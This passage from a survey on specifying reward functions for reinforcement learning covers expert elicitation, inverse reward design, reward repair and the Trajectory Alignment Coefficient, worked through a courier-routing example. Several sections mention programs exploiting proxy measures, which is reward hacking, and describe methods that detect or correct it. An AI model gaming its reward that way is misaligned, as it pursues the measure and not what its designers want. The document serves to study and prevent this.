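| Avoid traffic and construction | Less time | Trip duration |
| Avoid tolls, save fuel | Lower cost | Trip cost |
| Drive safely | Fewer collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk |
| Drive smoothly | Less discomfort for passengers | Passenger satisfaction |

If asked why, a dispatcher who wants to avoid turns would probably say that they slow the van down, so the designer would count minutes and leave turns out. Asking why the ring road matters would show that it matters only because it is quick, before anyone gives the program points for driving on it.

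A measure may again be only a substitute for what people care about. Peak acceleration, for example, is a substitute for collisions, and penalizing it also discourages an emergency stop for a pedestrian. Shi and Knox suggest using several measures when a program could exploit one, so that the program can do well on all of them only by doing roughly what people want. Someone still has to think of how each measure could fail.

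### Removing measures that repeat each other

The resulting list may still count the same thing twice, so the designer draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Each measure has a cost, such as the price of a sensor. The designer marks the measures that the reward function must account for, and an algorithm finds the cheapest set that covers them. A measure is covered if it is in the set, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered.

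Suppose a courier firm wants to account for the driver's wages and the fuel used. Wages depend on minutes, while fuel depends on both minutes and hard braking. The arrows are:

- minutes → wages
- minutes → fuel
- hard braking → fuel

With invented costs of 2 for minutes, 3 for hard braking, 2 for wages and 4 for fuel, the main options are as follows.

| Measures in the set | Cost | Wages covered? | Fuel covered? |
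|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 2 | Yes | No, because hard braking is missing |
| Wages and fuel | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Minutes and fuel | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Minutes and hard braking | 5 | Yes | Yes |

The algorithm would choose minutes and hard braking. In general, a set of measures works exactly when it blocks every path from a starting cause to a required measure. Finding the cheapest such set is a standard problem that computers solve quickly. Its cost, 5 here, equals the most water that could flow along the arrows if each measure were a pipe with capacity equal to its cost.

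The answer depends on an accurate graph, which Shi and Knox assume somebody can supply. If heavy parcels also increase fuel use and nobody drew that arrow, the algorithm would drop fuel from the reward function and leave that effect uncounted.

Removing a redundant measure can also make the specification too simple. In the courier example, minutes determine whether a trip is late, so a set that contains minutes covers lateness, and the algorithm drops lateness as a separate term. The graph records that minutes cause lateness but not how much worse a late trip is, so the program would choose route B, as it did when the dispatcher forgot the deadline. A designer would have to notice this and put lateness back by hand.

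### Setting the weights by halving

Like EARS, Shi and Knox fit the weights by asking for comparisons between invented trajectories, but they choose each pair so that the answer rules out about half of the weights still possible.

Suppose the dispatcher treats a dollar of tolls as equal to two minutes but can't say so, and the designer knows only that the number of minutes is between 0 and 10. All the trips are well within the deadline.

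| Would you accept this many extra minutes to save $1? | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 0 to 5 |
| 2.5 | No | 0 to 2.5 |
| 1.25 | Yes | 1.25 to 2.5 |
| 1.875 | Yes | 1.875 to 2.5 |

With more weights, each answer rules out part of a multidimensional region instead of part of a range. The number of questions needed grows a little faster than the number of weights, and doubling the precision adds only a few questions per weight.

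Each question concerns only what the earlier answers left open, so the answers can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also means the method can't detect a mistake. If the dispatcher misunderstands the first question and says yes, the range becomes 5 to 10. Correct answers after that can only move the estimate down towards 5, so it can never reach 2. A designer could repeat a few questions, as in policy capturing, to catch such mistakes.

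The procedure is best at excluding inputs that don't matter. It does less to prevent omissions, because it begins by asking for an exhaustive list, which Bond's students failed to produce. The paper describes the method and its mathematics but reports no test with people, so nobody has shown that experts can reliably answer a chain of why-questions.

### Letting one answer settle many cases

A weighted sum is a poor fit when one failing should override everything else. Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025), in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, instead ask experts for verdicts on whole combinations of factors. The result, which they call an expert mental model, contains a verdict for every combination. To save time, they work out most of these verdicts from a few answers.

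The saving depends on monotonicity, which means that improving a factor never makes the verdict worse. So an expert who accepts a case must also accept every case that is at least as good on every factor, and an expert who rejects a case must also reject every case that is no better on any factor.

The paper's worked example is about whether a research team should write a grant proposal. It uses seven yes-or-no factors: fit with the funding call, preparation, feasibility, finances, partners, compliance, and impact with manageable risk. These give 2⁷ = 128 combinations.

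| Case shown to the expert | Verdict | What follows | Newly settled | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only partners, compliance and impact are missing | No | No whenever all three are missing | 16 | 16 |
| Only preparation and finances are missing | Yes | Yes whenever the other five are present | 4 | 20 |
| Only fit is missing | No | No whenever fit is missing | 56 | 76 |
| Only feasibility, partners and impact are missing | Yes | Yes whenever the other four are present | 7 | 83 |

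The question about fit settles the most combinations because half of them, 64, lack it. The expert had already rejected eight of those because they also lack partners, compliance and impact. The last question covers eight combinations, but the one with everything in place was settled earlier. After four answers, 45 combinations remain unsettled. They are close to the boundary between yes and no, so settling them takes more questions per combination.

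This method handles both errors of form well. It can represent a veto, such as the one on poor fit, or an interaction in which two factors matter only together. It doesn't add interactions just because the expert says everything depends on everything else. A complete model also shows which factors are irrelevant, because changing them never changes the verdict.

However, the method can't reveal a factor that nobody listed. Kovalerchuk and Fegley recount an earlier study in which a radiologist answered questions about mammograms described by 11 yes-or-no features. The answers produced two rules, one for recommending a biopsy and one for suspecting cancer. By grouping the features, the researchers needed as few as 36 answers for both rules, instead of the 4,096 needed to ask about every combination of features for each rule, and the session took less than an hour. But when tested on 30 cases,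 the rules matched the radiologist's own diagnosis in only 18. The other 12 diagnoses depended on features outside the list.

This evidence comes from a real domain expert, though only one. The questioning was efficient and the rules were consistent, but 40% of the diagnoses depended on something the questions left out.

Kovalerchuk and Fegley use a language model to suggest factors. For the grant decision, they used Perplexity, an AI search service, which produced 20 reasonable but generic questions. One was whether the team had identified partners, but not whether it had an established relationship with them. Perplexity also generated rules for combining the answers, such as deciding yes if at least six of seven groups were favourable, but no justification for the cut-off.

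A calculation in the paper shows why such guesses are risky. Suppose a team submits a proposal whenever seven particular answers out of the 20 are yes and at least one of the other 13 is too. A language model might guess a stricter rule that requires yes for 12 particular answers and at least three of the other eight. The two rules agree on more than 99% of all combinations of answers, because both reject nearly everything. Yet the guessed rule rejects 97.3% of the proposals that the team would submit. Both rules were invented for illustration, so this figure doesn't measure how well language models guess.

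Monotonicity can also fail. For Slovic's first broker, whether a high dividend yield was good depended on profit margins, so neither a higher nor a lower yield was always better. If nobody notices this, the method infers wrong verdicts for cases the expert never sees. The designer could restore monotonicity by replacing yield with the question "Is the yield right for these margins?", but the broker then has to make that judgement each time, and the answers don't show how yield and margins interact.

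A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show which of two acceptable routes is better. The method allows scales with more levels, but they require more questions. Kovalerchuk and Fegley describe their case studies as proofs of concept, and have not yet tested the method on real proposals against a language model working alone.

### What each format costs the expert

Experts have little time to answer questions. *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that one data scientist said an expert could spare about an hour a week. Park and colleagues built a tool called Ziva, which shows an expert a few representative texts and asks them to justify the label on each. They compared five formats for these justifications, using restaurant reviews labelled positive or negative. They used lay people in place of experts, reasoning that most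 people know enough about restaurants.

| What the participant did | Average time | Usefulness to data scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words that justified the label | 39 seconds | 12.5 |
| Shortened the review to what justified the label | 107 seconds | 17.5 |
| Edited the review until the label no longer fitted | 107 seconds | 22.5 |
| Highlighted words under topic headings | 37 seconds | 22.5 |
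| Marked which words named a topic and which described it | 82 seconds | 30 |

The times come from 12 people, with only three to five using each format. The usefulness points combine rankings from seven data scientists, who liked plain highlighting least, though it was among the quickest formats for participants. In a larger test with 88 online workers, those who used plain highlighting felt more successful than those who shortened reviews or marked topics and descriptions. But they also reported more stress than users of three other formats, so speed is not a reliable guide to how demanding a format feels.

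Before justifying any labels, the 12 participants sorted ten restaurant reviews into topics they chose themselves. Each person created about four topics, and the group created ten distinct topics in total. Park and colleagues then tried to place three new reviews under each person's topics and succeeded in only 25 of 36 attempts. Looking at real examples had not given the participants a complete list of topics, even for a subject as familiar as restaurants.

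The editing format is slow, but it is useful well beyond reviews. It came from a data scientist on a legal project, who asked experts to change a case as little as possible until its label changed. An edit that changes the label is direct evidence that the edited input matters, and the size of the edit can reveal a threshold. An interviewer could show the dispatcher routes A, B and C and ask for the smallest cut in B's travel time that would make it the best choice. Cutting B from 38 minutes to 36 lowers its true cost only to 56, still above A's 42. At 35 minutes, the late penalty disappears and B's cost falls to 35. The dispatcher would say that B needs to be three minutes shorter, and the interviewer could then ask what is special about 35 minutes.

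## How can a wrong specification be caught after it is written?

Even careful questioning may miss hard braking, and the finished reward function will not show the omission. Designers usually check a reward function by training an agent and watching what it does, but Booth and colleagues found that good behaviour in one training run is weak evidence that the function is correct. Researchers have developed other checks. A program can treat the reward function as a clue to what the designer wanted, software can search for situations likely to expose errors, or a designer can compare the function's ranking of trips with an expert's.

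### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Designers write a reward function with particular situations in mind, and it may be wrong for others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume only that the function leads to good behaviour in the training environment, the setting it was written for. The program then uses Bayes' rule to work out which true reward functions could have led the designer to write this one:

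P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × R(w, v)) / Z(w)

- *v* is the set of weights the designer wrote, and *w* is a candidate for the true weights.
- P(w) is the candidate's probability before the program sees *v*.
- R(w, v) is the total reward, by the candidate's weights, of the behaviour that *v* produces in training.
- β is larger the more skilful the program assumes the designer to be.
- Z(w) adds up exp(β × R(w, u)) for every set of weights *u* that the designer could have written. Without it, a candidate that gave a high reward to everything would look more probable than it should.

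Suppose the courier firm's designer considered only routes A and B, and gave hard braking no weight because the dispatcher never mentioned it. The reward function picks A. Suppose also that half of the reward functions the designer could have written pick A and half pick B. The table compares three equally likely candidates for the true cost, with β set to 0.1.

| Points per hard braking | Points per dollar of tolls | Cost of A | Cost of B | Chance that the designer's function picks A | Probability of the candidate afterwards |
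|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 42 | 58 | 0.83 | 49% |
| 10 | 2 | 42 | 58 | 0.83 | 49% |
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 58 | 0.04 | 2% |

The third candidate is now unlikely, because a designer who minded tolls that much would have wanted route B. But the program has learned nothing about hard braking, since neither route has any.

When route C becomes available, the program draws a sample of candidates and picks the route with the lowest worst-case cost. If the sample contains only the first two candidates, route A costs 42 under both, while route C costs 28 under one and 58 under the other. The program therefore picks A, even though C is better under the stated reward function. If the third candidate is also in the sample, A's worst-case cost rises to 90 and the program no longer picks it, so one improbable candidate can change a cautious choice.

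Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a grid called Lavaland. A simulated designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and writes a reward function for a map with no lava. The test map has lava on 5% of its squares. A robot that follows the reward function literally may drive straight across the lava, but the cautious robot goes round it, because the training map had no lava and any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there.

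In another version, two sensors agree about every square in training, but on the test map one reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. The cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors identify, so the method can also protect against relying on an input that was only correlated with success in training.

### When the missing input is not a feature

In the first version, the robot had a feature for lava, which a designer who forgot about lava would probably not have built. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tried a harder version in which the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings. The designer fitted the reward function to readings from dirt, grass and targets. Lava produced different readings, so the candidate reward functions scored it differently and the cautious robot still avoided it. Both the literal robot and the cautious one did worse when a classifier first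 sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because the labels are not a weighted sum of the readings. It had to find weights on the readings that matched behaviour planned from the labels, and also estimate how uncertain those weights were.

A missing input can therefore be caught only if it leaves some trace in the data. Route C is faster than A and has no toll, so if the courier firm records only minutes and tolls, every candidate that penalises delay and tolls ranks C above A. Because the candidates agree, the program does not become cautious.

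The method also fails if none of the candidates is close to the true reward function. For example, if every candidate is a weighted sum of minutes and tolls, none of them includes the 35-minute deadline.

Caution also has a drawback, because the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. For example, a van might never try a new bypass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the program could instead use its uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

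Their experiments involved no people, and the model treats a designer's mistakes as random. But many of Booth's participants made the same mistake, and some wrote reward functions that failed even in the easier layout. A reward function that fails in the setting it was written for is misleading evidence about what the designer wants.

### Combining and repairing reward functions

Designers may find it easier to write a reward function that works in one situation than one that works in all of them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets them write a separate function for each situation. A program then treats each function as independent evidence and multiplies the probabilities to find weights that fit them all.

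In the two main studies, 30 online workers adjusted weights for a grid task and 60 did so for a robot arm. Writing a separate function for each situation took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single function for all of them, and led to 69.8% less regret in new situations. In follow-up studies on the grid, the advantage of separate functions was clearest when each situation contained three or four of the five relevant features, but the two methods did about equally well when each contained two or all five.

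These workers were not domain experts, and the researchers showed them the behaviour they had to produce. The results are therefore about how people encode a goal, not whether they can say what it is. Still, the method would suit experts who think one case at a time, as Fischhoff suspected many do.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that keeps the designer's reward function and adds a correction learned from preference comparisons. The correction depends on the step the agent takes, so a courier program could learn to subtract 10 points whenever the van brakes hard and leave the rest of the reward function unchanged. A bad reward function may need corrections at only a few kinds of step, and the method uses targeted exploration to find them. On a set of reward-hacking tests, it needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning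 a reward function from scratch. To learn the braking penalty, however, the method needs data that record hard braking and people who object to it when they compare trips.

### Choosing situations that expose errors

Designers often discover a fault when the system meets a situation they had not considered. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes software meant to find such situations earlier. After the designer writes each version of the reward function, the software proposes a new situation. The designer watches how the system behaves in it and revises the function.

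The software builds on inverse reward design. It keeps a set of candidate reward functions and looks for the situation that should reduce its uncertainty the most:

information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the designer's next answer

Suppose two candidates are equally likely, one with no penalty for hard braking and one with a 10-point penalty, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. Comparing only routes A and B would provide no information, because A scores highest under both candidates. Adding route C separates them, because C scores highest under one and A under the other. If the designer's revision reliably shows which route is right, it provides the full bit of information.

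He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane of a road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward function was a weighted sum of six features, such as speed and distance from other cars. Fourteen robotics experts, all from the researchers' own institution, designed reward functions for the way they would like the car to drive. They worked through four rounds with each of three ways of choosing situations:

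- the most informative situation;
- the most difficult one, with other cars and cones close by;
- a random one.

The researchers then ran the reward functions in a separate set of situations and counted violations of seven rules. The rules covered driving too fast or too slowly, uncomfortable force, hitting a car or an object, leaving the road and driving in the wrong lane. Informative situations led to the fewest violations on average.

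Useful situations did not always look difficult. In one, the car crashed on a fairly empty road. The difficult situations tended to be repetitive, and the designers had probably dealt with their problems in earlier rounds. In some of the situations that experts rated as the worst failures, such as near-collisions, the car broke none of the seven rules, so a search for rule violations alone would have missed them.

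Because a person watches the behaviour, this approach can reveal an input that nobody listed. The designer can then add a feature, and the software recalculates its candidates using all the earlier reward functions. But finding such an input is partly luck, because the software looks for situations where the existing candidates disagree. The search is also limited to situations the simulator can produce. The simulated road had no ice, so the search could not have shown that the car should slow down for it.

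The experts were describing their own taste in driving, which made them both domain experts and reward designers. A dispatcher who can't write a reward function would need a designer to make the revisions.

### Scoring a reward function against a ranking

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient lets a designer check a reward function without training an agent. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward function ranks the same ones by their totals, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

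coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number that are in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

A dispatcher who correctly judges the three courier routes ranks A first, with B and C tied. The table compares this ranking with several stated costs. X is zero in every row.

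| Stated cost | A | B | C | P | Q | Y | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 42 | 58 | 58 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hard brakings left out | 42 | 58 | 28 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 points added per turn | 78 | 70 | 82 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Late penalty left out | 42 | 38 | 58 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 points added if tolls exceed $5 | 62 | 58 | 58 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 point added per turn | 54 | 62 | 66 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
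| Tolls left out | 30 | 58 | 58 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The coefficient detects all four errors that earlier led to a regret of 16, but it doesn't show which one was made, since three very different mistakes score 0. It also drops to 0.82 for a small penalty on turns, even though that penalty doesn't change the program's choice.

The last row is more worrying, because a reward function that omits tolls gets a perfect score. If the dispatcher also ranks the new bridge route, which takes 25 minutes and has a $20 toll, P stays at 2, Q rises to 3, and the coefficient falls to −0.2. The trajectories therefore have to be varied. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, which introduced the coefficient, suggests producing them with agents partly trained on different reward functions.

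An expert may not have to rank many trajectories. In the paper's tests on the hungry-and-thirsty task, scores based on sets of 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200. For sets of 25, the average was 0.93. A task with more inputs would probably need larger sets.

The person can also rank gambles. In the paper's example, a reward function gives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A 90% chance of a safe drive with a 10% chance of a crash is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so it scores higher than staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings would then disagree on one of the six pairs, so the coefficient would be (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

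Designers can add potential-based shaping to aid training without changing the coefficient, as long as the trajectories in each pair start the same way and the task has no fixed end.

### Whether the score helps designers

The same paper reports a study of 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. They saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories in the hungry-and-thirsty task, then each made four choices between two reward functions in each condition. A choice was successful if agents trained with the chosen function did better than those trained with the other.

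| Information provided | Workload, from 1 to 7 | Successful choices |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 3.19 | 65% |
| Reward functions and coefficient | 1.96 | 93% |
| Reward functions, coefficient and a chart of the two rankings | 1.83 | 95% |

Both improvements were statistically significant. Most participants liked the version with the chart best, and one explained that it showed which trajectories were out of order. Participants took about half as long with the coefficient alone, though this difference was not significant and does not include the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

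Choosing between two finished functions is much easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting eight weights for a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. All of them could see the totals their weights gave to 15 pairs of trajectories, and six also saw the coefficient.

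Agents trained with the final weights landed on the target in 63% of attempts for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. The difference was significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain because each group had only five or six people. The group with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload, but the work was still tedious, with an average of 44 adjustments per person, compared with 50 in the other group.

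### When the ranking is wrong

Neither study tested whether a domain expert can provide a good ranking. In the first, the researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the true aim of the task, so it was correct by design. In the second, one of the researchers judged the pairs of video clips.

A wrong ranking can make a bad reward function look perfect. If the dispatcher ranks the courier routes on a map that shows only minutes and tolls, the order will be C, A, B. The reward function that omits hard braking gives this same order and scores 1, while the correct function scores 0.

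Muslimani and colleagues also developed Soft-TAC, a version of the coefficient that a program can use to learn a reward function from comparisons. For each pair, it calculates

*y* × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards, *y* is 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and −1 if they prefer the second, and α sets how sharply the score responds to the difference. Training raises the average of this quantity. The tanh function levels off, so a pair that the reward function gets badly wrong has little influence on the weights. Under the usual method, such a pair keeps pulling on them.

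This makes learning less sensitive to occasional mistakes. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as α grows without limit, wrong answers don't change the best reward function if each pair is more likely to get a right answer than a wrong one. The dispatcher with the incomplete map doesn't meet this condition, because they would prefer C to A about 80% of the time.

On the landing task, Soft-TAC learned from 148 human comparisons and produced successful landings in 70% of attempts, compared with 50% for the usual method. That difference was not significant, and the task's original reward function achieved 100%.

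Muslimani and colleagues count it as an advantage that Soft-TAC largely ignores pairs the reward function can't fit, whether the cause is human error or a factor missing from the features. But a designer needs to know about a missing factor. If the data contain only minutes and tolls, no sensible weights can fit the dispatcher's preference for A over C, so Soft-TAC would largely ignore it. It would be wise to show the designer such pairs before training discounts them.

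### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

Each approach can catch any of the four errors, but only under certain conditions. Inverse reward design just makes the program cautious, while the other two show a person that something is wrong.

| Error | Inverse reward design | Choosing new situations | Comparing rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few inputs | The data contain some trace of the missing input | The designer notices its effect on the behaviour | The ranked trips differ in that input |
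| Too many inputs | Training left open whether the input matters | The input leads to visibly bad behaviour | The input changes the order of some trips |
| Too simple a form | Some candidates include the threshold or interaction | A situation makes the threshold or interaction matter | Some trips fall on each side of the threshold, or show the interaction |
| Too complex a form | Some candidates lack the extra threshold or interaction | The extra term leads to visibly bad behaviour | The extra term changes the order of some trips |

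The designer still has to find out which error caused a disagreement. One useful test is whether any choice of weights would resolve it. In the landing study, participants had only weights to adjust because Muslimani and colleagues assumed that the eight features were sufficient, which a real designer can't assume.

Suppose the dispatcher makes two choices between routes without hard braking:

- a free 34-minute route over a 30-minute route with a $3 toll;
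- a 32-minute route with a $3 toll over a free 36-minute route.

In both cases, paying $3 saves four minutes, but the dispatcher pays only in the second. No fixed weights on minutes and tolls can produce both choices. The designer should first repeat the questions in case one answer was a slip. If the answers stay the same, adjusting the weights further won't help, and the reward function needs another input or a different form.
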